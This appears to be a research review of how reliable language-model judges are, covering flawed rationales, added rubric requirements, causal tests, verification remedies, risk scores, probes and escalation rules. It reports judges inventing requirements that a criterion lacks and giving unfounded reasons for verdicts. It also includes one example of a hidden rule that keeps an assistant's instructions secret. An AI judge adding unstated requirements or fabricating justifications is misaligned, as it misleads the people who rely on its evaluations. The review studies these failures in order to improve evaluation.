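Checking a judge's claims about the content of a response is harder than checking a claim about an author against a record, because it requires knowing what is wrong with the response. Li and colleagues therefore planted the errors themselves. They took 2,092 questions with known answers in medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge, and had GPT-4o write a flawed answer to each. Each flawed answer contained one error of a chosen type: a fabricated fact, a reversed logical relationship, a claim stated too strongly or a missing qualification. There were 523 questions for each type. Seven judges then compared the flawed answer with the correct one and explained their choice in two to four sentences.

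Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked whether 700 rationales for correct verdicts, 100 from each judge, named the planted error. It accepted 622 and rejected 78. A person reviewed all 78 rejections and agreed with 68. The other 10 rationales had named the error. Six of them concerned a missing qualification, where the rationale has to describe something that isn't in the text. The person also reviewed 42 of the accepted rationales and agreed with every acceptance.

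In about 10% of cases, the judge picked the right answer without identifying what was wrong with the other one. The true share could be as high as 16%, because finding no errors in a sample of 42 still allows for errors in up to about 7% of the accepted rationales. The reviewer could also see Claude's decisions, which probably made agreement more likely.

Not all of these failures are inventions. Claude had to reject rationales that complained about some other fault, which could be made up, but also those that merely called the right answer "more accurate", which invent no fault. In both cases the stated reason can't explain why the verdict was right, so the judge may have been reacting to something else or may have been lucky. A test that counts only verdicts gives full credit in both cases.

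Li and colleagues also calculate how often a judge gets both the verdict and the reason right, using 245 hard questions that at least one judge had answered wrongly. When GPT-4o-mini's verdict was correct, its rationale named the error 75.0% of the time, a very uncertain estimate with a 95% interval from 25% to 100%. But its verdicts were so rarely correct that it got both the verdict and the reason right on only 20.3% of the questions, compared with 76.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

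A language model that checks rationales can also make mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was harsher than the human reviewer on judges from its own family, though it might have been expected to favour them. It accepted half of the 26 rationales by Claude models in the reviewed sample, while the reviewer accepted 73%. GPT-4o, the second checker, agreed with the reviewer on 85.8% of the whole sample, compared with 91.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

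### Coherent arguments for the wrong response

The planted errors show how often a judge gives a poor reason for a correct verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues looked at the reasons judges gave for wrong verdicts. Their benchmark has 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator and each of the twelve judges chose a winner or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and wrote a reason for each choice.

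To find out what the judges' rationales argued for, the researchers gave 390 of them to human readers in English, Norwegian and Urdu. The readers saw neither the question nor the responses, and had to say which response the rationale preferred. Where the judge had disagreed with the human label, the readers named the judge's choice for 87% of the rationales and the label's choice for 2%. For most of the remaining 11%, they couldn't tell. The readers also identified the right preference in 99% of 75 rationales written by people, which shows they could do the task.

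A reviewer who checks only whether an explanation supports its verdict would therefore approve nearly nine in ten of these wrong verdicts. The 2% figure also suggests that judges rarely reason their way to the right response and then name the other one, at least on this benchmark. If they did this often, the readers would have recovered the labelled verdict much more often.

Mikhailov and colleagues tried to automate this check with a natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text supports or contradicts another. On the same rationales, the model recovered the judge's verdict 70% of the time and the labelled verdict 14% of the time. Using it to search for wrong letters would produce many false alarms.

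By this automatic measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rationales matched its own verdicts 86.9% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people's rationales and their own labels. But Gemini's rationales matched the human label only 58.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4's rationales matched its own verdicts less often (70.9%) but covered more of the reasons people gave than any other judge's.

Rationales for wrong verdicts scored 21 to 23 out of 100 for covering the annotator's reasons, compared with 36 to 39 for right ones. When the judges assessed all the criteria in one call, their rationales also contradicted the annotator more often when the verdict was wrong. The researchers didn't check these scores against human readers' judgments. A designer can only calculate the scores where a person has already written a rationale, so they are of little use for deciding whether to accept a new verdict.

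A "wrong" verdict in this study is one that disagrees with a single annotator, whose work another person then reviewed. For naturalness or overall quality, a coherent argument for the other response may reflect a difference in taste rather than an invention. The most suspicious cases are those where the annotator saw a tie. On 8.9% of comparisons, the five best judges all gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed. In 57% of these cases, the judges named a winner where the annotator saw a tie. A judge that has to justify a preference between two equal responses must cite some difference, and it may exaggerate or invent one. However, the study measured which verdict each rationale supported, not whether its statements were true.

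### Adding requirements and accepting partial evidence

A judge can also invent the standard it applies. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 rubric checks. In each check, the judge decided whether one long piece of work met one criterion. Of these checks, 1,615 concerned research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and 843 concerned coding-agent records averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every check independently. They agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest by going back to the evidence.

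The best judges did about as well as the annotators. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports, and GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on the coding records. The two groups of annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% when measured against the final labels.

Peng and colleagues then read the strongest models' wrong verdicts and compared the judges' justifications with people's reasons. They identified two main failures. In *partial satisfaction*, the judge treats fragmentary evidence as meeting the whole criterion. In *requirement expansion*, it adds a condition that the criterion doesn't contain, such as a particular wording. Because this was a manual reading, it is better evidence that the failures exist than of how common they are.

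One of their examples, condensed from a real case, concerns an assistant with hidden instructions never to reveal passwords or keys, and never to mention this rule. When a user asks for a secret key, the assistant refuses, but explains that a strict rule forbids exposing secrets. The judge must decide whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. It answers yes, because the assistant refused to reveal secrets. That justification is true, but it doesn't address whether the assistant disclosed its instructions.

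These failures lead to opposite errors in a verifier that applies a criterion to guidance. If the judge adds a requirement, for example that a hint must show its working, it may reject a correct hint, which is wrongful dismissal. If it treats partial evidence as enough, it may accept a hint that meets only half of the criterion, which can lead to wrongful trust.

The same judge can be strict on one task and lenient on another. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 was strict and often turned optional conditions into requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On the research reports, GPT-5.4 and Gemini were lenient and Claude was strict. On average, the three models' errors overlapped by only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding records. A designer therefore has to measure both overly strict and overly lenient errors on the task in question.

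Better instructions may not be enough to fix either failure. The prompt for research reports already told judges to answer "no" if the report only partially addressed the criterion, but they still accepted partial evidence. Peng and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt on a fifth of the benchmark. On the coding records, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, which would make sense if Qwen had been too lenient and Kimi had not. But the sample was small. If it had the same mix of labels as the full set, "no" was the right answer for only about 30 of its coding checks.

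### Did the false statement cause the verdict?

A false statement in a rationale may have led the judge to its verdict, or the judge may have already favoured one response and written the statement to support it. A language model writes from beginning to end, so a rationale that follows the verdict can't have caused it. When the rationale comes first, either explanation is possible. Li and colleagues' prompt, for example, told the judge to decide, then explain, then state its verdict. The output began with the explanation, so the text doesn't show any decision the judge made beforehand.

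In the integer-counting problem from Zheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4 miscounted only when it could see response B, which is good evidence that B's text caused the false count. But an ordinary rerun like this doesn't show that the false count caused the verdict, because GPT-4 might have preferred B for its layout and also adopted its number. To test this, someone could correct the count in the rationale, let GPT-4 continue, and see whether it still chose B.

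A designer can estimate how much a false claim affected a single verdict by repeating the test. Suppose the judge chooses A in 18 of 20 continuations from a rationale that contains the claim, but in only 5 of 20 when the claim is removed. The claim then raised the probability of choosing A from about 25% to about 90%. Rerunning each verdict once, as in the 44-claim example, can show that some verdicts depended on the claim, but not which 9 of the 15 changed verdicts did.

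If the verdict stays the same without the claim, the judge may have added the claim to justify a choice it had already made. But the judge may also have had two reasons, either of which would have been enough. Removing the claim would then change nothing, even if both reasons had influenced the choice. It helps to run the opposite test and insert the claim into a rationale that didn't contain it. If the judge often switches to the response that the claim favours, the claim can mislead it, whether or not it did so in the original case.

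Both tests also make the judge continue from text that someone else edited, which it might never have written itself. Reasoning models are harder to test because they write hidden reasoning before the rationale. If a false claim first appeared in that reasoning, deleting it from the visible rationale would leave the original in place. A more thorough check would require signals from inside the model.

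One simple policy is to discard any rationale that mentions an author and ask the judge again until it produces one that doesn't. This should help if the false claims cause wrong verdicts. But if they only justify the verdicts, the judge will give the same verdict with a better-looking reason, and the error will be harder to find.

### Comparing the remedies

A designer could require quotations that a program can check, give each response a fixed identifier, or have the judge assess each response separately before comparing them. The table shows what each remedy should be able to do, based on how it works.

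| Problem | Quotations checked by code | Fixed identifiers | Separate assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented author | Catches it if claims about authors also need a quotation | No effect | No effect |
| Misassigned content | Catches most cases | Makes it less likely | Prevents it in the separate notes |
| Wrong letter | No effect | Catches it if the judge must also copy the start of its choice | No effect |
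| False fact copied from a response | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Added requirement | Catches it if the judge must quote the criterion | No effect | No effect |

The judge supports each statement about a response with an exact quotation, and a program searches the response for that quotation. In the Mona Lisa case, the program would have searched assistant A's list for "Mona Lisa", found nothing and rejected the rationale. It would have accepted the false count of 20 integers, because response B did contain that number.

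A claim that a response omits something is harder to check, since the judge can't quote words that aren't there. When the judge compares two responses, it can quote the missing qualification from the better one, and the program can confirm that the other response lacks those words. This fails if the other response makes the same point in different words. When the judge uses a rubric, it should quote the part of the criterion that the work fails to meet, which is impossible if the judge has added the requirement itself. It should also give one quotation for each condition in the criterion, so that evidence for one condition isn't taken as evidence for all of them.

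The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Proof-Before-Preference, which requires notes with quotations, nearly eliminated the effect of authorship labels in Tapwal and colleagues' experiment. But they measured how much the verdicts shifted, not whether the quotations were accurate. None of the studies by Li, Mikhailov and Peng and their colleagues tested a program that checks quotations.

**Identifiers.** Each response gets a short code, such as K7 or M2, that stays with it when the order changes, which prevents lookup errors after a swap. The judge gives the code of its choice and copies the first few words of that response. If the code and the words don't match, the program asks the judge again.

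Peng and colleagues used something similar when a judge checked several criteria in one call. They gave each criterion its own identifier and told the judge to repeat it instead of relying on the order. They didn't compare this with a version without identifiers, so the benefit is unmeasured. The codes could themselves bias the judge, as the placebo labels seem to have done in Tapwal and colleagues' tests, so the program should assign them at random for each pair.

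A judge that **assesses each response separately** can't attribute B's content to A, because it writes its notes on A without seeing B. It could still mix up the two sets of notes when it compares them, but the notes are shorter than the responses and already carry the right identifier. This is the best tested of the three remedies. PREPAIR, which works this way, raised judges' average accuracy on adversarial pairs. That test measured verdicts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from fewer false statements in the reasoning.

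Results conflict on whether to use a separate call for each criterion. On the coding records, every model that Peng and colleagues tested became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. On research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions. With short responses, Mikhailov and colleagues found that when judges wrote rationales, separate calls lowered the average score by 3.0 points compared with a single call, and all twelve judges did worse. The rationales were also about twice as long. Separate calls probably help most when the judge has to find evidence in a very long record, and may just lead it to write more when the text is short.

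None of these remedies stops a judge from copying a false fact from the response it is assessing, as GPT-4 did with the integers. To avoid this, the judge has to establish the fact without seeing either response. MirageCheck does this for medical images, and the same approach could work for counting the days between 1 March and 1 May. The judge would first answer "How many days are there in March?" in a conversation that contained neither response, then compare its answer with the two calculations.

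## Deciding which individual verdicts to accept

A judge that picks the right response in 80% of pairs may be right 97% of the time on some kinds of pair and 55% of the time on others. A system that acts on each verdict therefore needs a way to identify the kind of pair, because the average accuracy doesn't show this.

In *selective acceptance*, the system acts on a verdict only if some score suggests that the verdict is reliable, and handles the other cases differently, for example by asking a person. Two numbers describe how well this works:

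- coverage = accepted verdicts / all verdicts
- error among accepted cases = wrong accepted verdicts / accepted verdicts

### What a lower error rate costs

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 verdicts, 200 of them wrong, and a program sorts all the verdicts by a reliability score into five groups of 200. From the highest-scoring group to the lowest, the groups contain 6, 14, 30, 60 and 90 errors. The system can accept every verdict or only those in the highest-scoring groups.

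| Verdicts accepted | Wrong among them | Error among accepted cases | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0 |
| 800 | 110 | 13.8% | 200 |
| 600 | 50 | 8.3% | 400 |
| 400 | 20 | 5% | 600 |
| 200 | 6 | 3% | 800 |

The first 200 reviews remove 90 errors, but the 200 reviews that reduce the number of accepted verdicts from 400 to 200 remove only 14. A review is worth doing if the chance of an error times the cost of an error is greater than the cost of the review. In the worst group, this is true when an error costs more than about 2.2 times as much as a review, and in the best group when it costs more than about 33 times as much.

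This assumes that people are always right. If reviewers made mistakes on 5% of the pairs in the best group, sending them those pairs would replace 6 errors with about 10.

The fallback can be a fixed rule instead of a person. For example, a verifier that decides whether to use guidance can fall back on always accepting it, if that works better than always rejecting it. The score then matters only when the verifier rejects the guidance, because when it accepts, the verdict and the fallback lead to the same answer.

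### Estimating risk from 30 judgments

All of this depends on a score that separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, built one called SCUR, which ranks the majority verdicts of a panel of judges by risk and needs no labels. On two of their five benchmarks, five open judges saw each pair of responses in both orders, with three versions of the instructions for each order (standard, strict, and one that told the judge to check the evidence first), giving 30 judgments per pair. Each judge answered with a single letter, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each letter.

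They then fitted a statistical model to these probabilities. For pair *i*, judge *j* and condition *c*, it has this form:

log-odds of choosing A = *aⱼ·qᵢ* + *bⱼ* + *δ꜀* + *κⱼ꜀* + noise

Here *qᵢ* is how strongly the panel as a whole leans towards response A, *aⱼ* is how closely the judge follows that lean, and *bⱼ* is the judge's general tendency to choose A. The effect of the condition has a part that all judges share (*δ꜀*) and a part specific to one judge (*κⱼ꜀*). The model predicts each judge's answer from the other judges' answers, and three signs count as risk:

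- *U*: the panel's predicted preference is close to 50:50.
- *C*: individual judges are unsure, or their answers don't fit the predictions.
- *S*: the usual effects of order and instructions are large enough to shift the preference on this pair.

SCUR converts each sign into a percentile *z* by comparing it with other unlabelled pairs, and combines them:

SCUR = 1 − [(1 − *z*ᵤ)(1 − *z*꜀)(1 − *z*ₛ)]^(1/3)

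One extreme sign is enough to produce a high score. In one case from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences, every judge on the panel chose response A, but the human preferred B. The first two percentiles were unremarkable (0.65 and 0.48), but the third was almost exactly 1, which gave a SCUR of 0.967.

The last column of the table is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would give 50%.

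| Benchmark | Judges | Panel wrong | Wrong in the lowest-risk half | Wrong verdict ranked riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (preferences) | 17 | 34.3% | 19.5% | 69.6% |
| HaluEval (invented facts) | 6 | 19.4% | 7.9% | 73.2% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 17 | 23.0% | 6.2% | 79.4% |
| LLMBar (following instructions) | 5 | 37.1% | 23.8% | 65.4% |
| LLMEval² (preferences) | 5 | 21.0% | 16.0% | 63.2% |

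The score is clearly informative. Judging by the figures, the panel got about 50% of the verdicts in the riskier half wrong on Chatbot Arena and LLMBar, so those verdicts were no more reliable than a coin toss. But a designer who needed an error rate below 5% could not accept even the safer half on any of the five benchmarks.

It is less clear that the 30 judgments and the statistical model are worth the effort. A simpler method averages the judges' probabilities from one ordinary run and treats a result near 50% as risky. Averaged over the benchmarks, its error in the lowest-risk half was 17.4%, compared with 14.7% for SCUR. On HaluEval the two methods were nearly equal. The two benchmarks with all 30 judgments had test sets of only 83 and 40 pairs, so SCUR's advantage was about two pairs on the first and less than one pair on the second.

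The evidence for SCUR is stronger when the judges agree. Ba and colleagues compared pairs on which exactly the same judges had voted the same way, so counting votes could not distinguish them. SCUR ranked the wrong verdict as riskier 69.3% of the time, compared with 61.0% for the averaged probabilities.

The score only ranks verdicts, though. Turning it into a rule such as "accept below 0.4" requires labelled pairs, because the same cutoff could mean an error rate of 6% on one task and 24% on another. If all the judges confidently make the same mistake under every condition, SCUR will rate their verdict as safe.

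### How much a judge's own confidence is worth

Using the judge's own confidence as the score takes much less compute. This confidence is either a number that the judge writes or the probability that it assigns to its verdict. Written confidence is often useless because it hardly varies, as with the judges that Dutta and Moharir challenged.

Probabilities can have the same problem. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open models decide which of two passages better answered a search query, with human relevance grades as the standard. Each model judged every pair in both orders. These are the results for the 2019 queries. Confidence is the average probability the model gave its verdict on pairs where it chose the same passage in both orders.

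| Judge | Reversed by the order swap | Right when stable | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 43.7% | 89.5% | 0.979 | 0.963 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% | 84.7% | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 87.8% | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.4% | 92.7% | 0.974 | 0.946 |

In about three quarters of the reversed pairs, the models were more than 95% confident in both orders, even though the two verdicts contradicted each other. Accepting only stable verdicts worked much better. For Qwen, this rule covers about 55% of pairs with an error of 7%, compared with about 27% when accepting every verdict from a single order.

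Yu and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a useful signal of reliability, which slightly overstates what their averages show. Qwen was nearly certain whether it was right or wrong, but its average remaining doubt was about twice as high when it was wrong (0.054) as when it was right (0.026), and a difference like that could still help to rank verdicts. In tests by Ba and colleagues, ranking verdicts by the judges' average confidence put wrong verdicts as riskier than right ones 72% of the time on HaluEval and 69% on MMLU, but only 50% on LLMBar, which is no better than guessing.

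Stronger models may also be better at estimating their own reliability. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 12 language models on detecting invented citations in bibliography entries. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 4 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Claude Opus 4.7, but 18 to 32 for the others. A designer therefore has to compare confidence with accuracy for each judge and task, which takes no extra runs if the labelled pairs already exist.

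Another possible signal is whether an answer survives questioning. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, had one model defend an answer to a multiple-choice question as a list of separate claims, while a second model challenged the weakest claim and finally accepted or rejected the answer. The system reported an answer only if the second model accepted it and the first had never changed it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 defending and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenging, the system reported 77% of answers to graduate-level science questions, and 84.2% of those were right. Accuracy on the rest was about 30 points lower. With GPT-5.4 and its mini version, the system reported only 43% of answers, but 97.6% of those were right.

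On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, some weaker combinations of models lost this advantage, and in some cases accepted answers were right less often than rejected ones. A challenger that doesn't understand the subject can't tell a good defence from a bad one. The method scores answers, and nobody appears to have tried it on a judge's choice between two responses.

### Finding a better verdict inside the judge

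A model computes many thousands of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another before it produces the letter of its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested whether these numbers contain a better prediction of the human label than the letter does. They studied 64 open-weight evaluators, which are models that anyone can download and inspect, on 14 datasets. The main comparison used 50 judges and eight sets of pairs. Their method has five steps:

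1. Collect human labels for a small sample of the pairs that the judge will see.
2. Measure how often the length of the responses alone predicts the label. If it does so less than about 75% of the time, average the judge's verdicts over both orders and stop here.
3. Otherwise, run the judge on each pair in both orders, save its activations just before the verdict, and average the two runs.
4. Train a *probe*, a very small classifier, to predict the human label from the activations. The judge itself stays unchanged.
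5. Use the probe's output as the verdict, and send cases near 50:50 to a person.

The small probe turns each layer's activations into a provisional verdict and learns how much weight to give each layer. It has 41 adjustable numbers for a judge with 40 layers. A larger probe uses a condensed version of the activations themselves. The table gives average accuracy in percent for five of the eight sets.

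| Pairs | Length alone | Judge, both orders averaged | Small probe | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

A probe could do well on LLMBar by learning only to choose the shorter response, since always doing so would score 80%. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of length and other surface features, such as formatting, before training. The larger probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. So the judges' activations contain information about quality that their verdicts don't reflect, though less than the headline figure of 84.6% suggests.

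The JudgeBench row is the most relevant for a verifier that has to find the correct answer, and the probes added nothing there. Probes help when a surface feature misleads the judge. If the judge can't solve the problem, it probably contains no better answer for them to recover.

Probes also gave no advantage on two sets of answers in Indian languages, where judges scored each answer separately against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram had predicted this, because an answer scored alone can't be preferred for being longer than another. But the judges' scores had almost no correlation with the human scores either, so these sets may have contained no signal for probes to recover.

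To find out which activations affect the verdict, the researchers edited activations in 41 of the judges during runs. Copying activations from another run began to change the verdict about 58% of the way through the layers, although the verdict only became readable at about 91%. Switching off a few attention heads, components that carry information between parts of the text, reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. The researchers could also remove the judges' length bias, but this did not improve agreement with people. These experiments show that the edited activations influence the verdict, but not that a judge uses the particular information a probe finds.

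On the sets where length was misleading, the probe's confidence was a much better guide to which verdicts to accept than the judge's own. On LLMBar, the judges tended to be more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. On JudgeBench, the probe's confidence was slightly worse than the judge's. When the researchers required 90% accuracy, the system could decide every pair in RewardBench 2 automatically, but none in the hardest sets of subjective preferences.

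The method needs access to activations, which rules out judges available only through a website or programming interface. It also needs labels from the task where it will be used. With 256 labels per task, the small probe averaged 68.2% accuracy over six judges and four benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for averaging the two orders. But a probe trained on LLMBar and used on RewardBench 2 lowered accuracy by 29 points. MentorCollab's trained verifier may have done badly on the commonsense puzzles for the same reason.

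A designer who has the labels and can change the judge should also consider training it. In another comparison with 256 labels, light fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 72.4%, while the small probe reached 63.4%.

### When a panel makes the same mistake

A designer without access to activations can still ask several judges and accept a verdict they agree on. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. The table below uses invented numbers to compare two panels of five judges, where each judge is right on 70% of decisive pairs. In the first panel, the judges' errors are independent. In the second, all five judges get the same 20% of pairs wrong, and their errors on the rest are independent.

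| | Independent errors | Shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict right | 84% | 79% |
| Pairs with a unanimous verdict | 17% | 61% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are wrong | 1% | 33% |

In the second panel, a unanimous verdict is less reliable than a single judge's verdict. Many of the unanimous verdicts come from the pairs that every judge gets wrong, because on the other pairs at least one judge often makes an independent mistake and breaks the agreement. A designer who saw only the votes might prefer this panel because its judges agree far more often.

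Labelled pairs quickly show whether judges' errors are correlated. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of pairs and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 9% of pairs, or 18 out of 200. In the second panel, both would be wrong on more than 40.

Real models do share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took the majority answer of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These models were answering questions, not judging responses. A decisive pair has only one wrong response, so judges that get the same pair wrong always agree with each other.

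Citation checking provides similar evidence. Almost all of the 12 models that Kim and colleagues tested had the most trouble with the same two kinds of fake citation, those with author lists swapped between two papers and those with a word or two changed in the title. Among real papers published after most of the models' training data ended, eight of the 12 models flagged between 60% and 89% as fake. A panel of those eight would usually agree that a real new paper was fake. Preferences between responses may not follow the same pattern, but missing knowledge and shared training data could affect them in the same way.

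The three strong models that Peng and colleagues compared as judges shared fairly few of their errors, so a second judge can be worth adding. It makes sense to choose one that is right where the first is wrong, even if its overall accuracy is slightly lower.

### Accept, reject or escalate

Instead of relying on more judges of the same kind, a system can pass its uncertain cases to a better and more expensive check. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out when it should do so. A cheap check gives each response a score from 0 to 1, and the system has three choices:

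- accept the response if the score is above an upper threshold
- reject it if the score is below a lower threshold
- otherwise, use the expensive check, such as a person or a program that tests the answer

For a verifier, the response is the guided answer, and the score is the judge's estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. Wrongful trust here means accepting a wrong answer, and wrongful dismissal means rejecting a right one.

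If the scores are calibrated, so that 80% of the responses with a score of 0.8 are right, the thresholds can be calculated from the losses assigned to checking and to each kind of mistake. For example, suppose the expensive check has a loss of 1, wrongly accepting a response has a loss of 10, and wrongly rejecting one has a loss of 4. At a score of *w*, the expected loss is 10 × (1 − *w*) for accepting and 4 × *w* for rejecting. Accepting therefore has the lowest expected loss above 0.9, and rejecting has the lowest below 0.25. Responses with scores in between should go to the expensive check.

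Besides being calibrated, the scores have to be close to 0 or 1 fairly often. A judge that gives every response a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the responses are right, but with these costs the system would escalate every case.

Real scores are rarely well calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues designed a procedure that adjusts the thresholds as the system runs. The designer sets a target for each type of error, such as accepting at most 5% of wrong responses without the expensive check. The upper threshold rises when the expensive check finds a wrong response that scored above it, and falls slightly when the check finds one that scored below it.

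The procedure also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the expensive check. Without these audits, no one would detect the wrong responses the system had accepted, and a judge that became overconfident could keep making mistakes.

The guarantee is unusually general, because it makes no assumption about the questions, the model or the quality of the cheap score. With probability 1 − *δ*, the error rate stays below the target *α* plus a margin:

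margin = (1 + 2*η*/*q*) / (*ηN*) + √(2 log(4/*δ*) / (*Nq*)) + log(4/*δ*) / (3*Nq*)

Here *N* is the number of wrong responses so far (or right ones, for wrongful dismissal), *q* is the smallest share of confident cases that the system audits, and *η* is the size of each threshold adjustment. With 1,000 wrong responses, *q* = 0.1, *η* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.05, the margin is about 35 percentage points, so a target of 5% guarantees only that the error rate stays below about 40%. It takes about 100,000 wrong responses to bring the margin down to 3 points. In the experiments the error rates settled near their targets, so the procedure seems to work much better in practice than the formula guarantees.

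The guarantee also assumes that the expensive check is always right. It controls errors only on average, so the system could still accept far too many wrong answers in one subject. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the system escalates.

A 5% target also doesn't directly control the error rate among accepted responses, because it limits only the share of wrong responses that the system accepts. If 200 of 1,000 responses are wrong, the system accepts about 10 of them. If it accepts 500 responses in total, about 2% of those are wrong. If 800 of the 1,000 are wrong, it accepts about 40 of them, and if it accepts only 150 responses in total, about 27% of those are wrong.

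Kiyani and colleagues tested the procedure on mathematics problems and small Sudoku puzzles, not on a judge's preferences. Using the strong check on every Sudoku step solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle, and using the weak check alone solved 33.6%. With both targets at 1%, the procedure solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. It reduced the number of strong checks by less on the hardest mathematics problems, because the weak check's scores were less decisive.

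*HALLMARK* shows how much the order of checks can matter. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 could call a citation-checking program as a tool, it caught 99.0% of invented citations but also flagged 43.1% of real ones. When the program ran first and passed only its uncertain cases to the model, the system caught the same share of invented citations but flagged only 3.7% of real ones. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat the second result as an upper bound.

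### A decision table for single verdicts

The table below is a starting point, and nobody has tested it as a whole. A verdict is stable if it stays the same when the order of the responses is swapped and when the judge is run again. Agreement between judges counts only if tests on labelled pairs have shown that they tend to make different mistakes. The deciding fact is one that settles which response is right, such as the number of days in March for the pair about 1 March to 1 May. It must be checked without relying on either response.

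A checked fact is stronger evidence than agreement between judges, because several judges can share a misconception that checking a calendar or using a calculator would expose. An error is costly if it would justify paying for a review. The fallback is whichever fixed rule did better on the labelled pairs. It is worth counting each row's errors on those pairs before using the table, since a row that looks safe may not be safe for a particular judge.

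| Verdict | Other judges | Deciding fact | If an error is cheap | If an error is costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Agree | Supports the verdict | Accept | Accept, with random audits |
| Stable | Agree | Not checked | Accept, with random audits | Check the fact or ask a person |
| Stable | Disagree | Supports the verdict | Accept | Ask a person |
| Stable | Disagree | Not checked | Use the fallback | Ask a person |
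| Stable | Agree or disagree | Contradicts the verdict | Reject the verdict | Ask a person |
| Unstable | Agree or disagree | Supports one response | Choose that response | Ask a person |
| Unstable | Agree or disagree | Not checked | Use the fallback | Ask a person |
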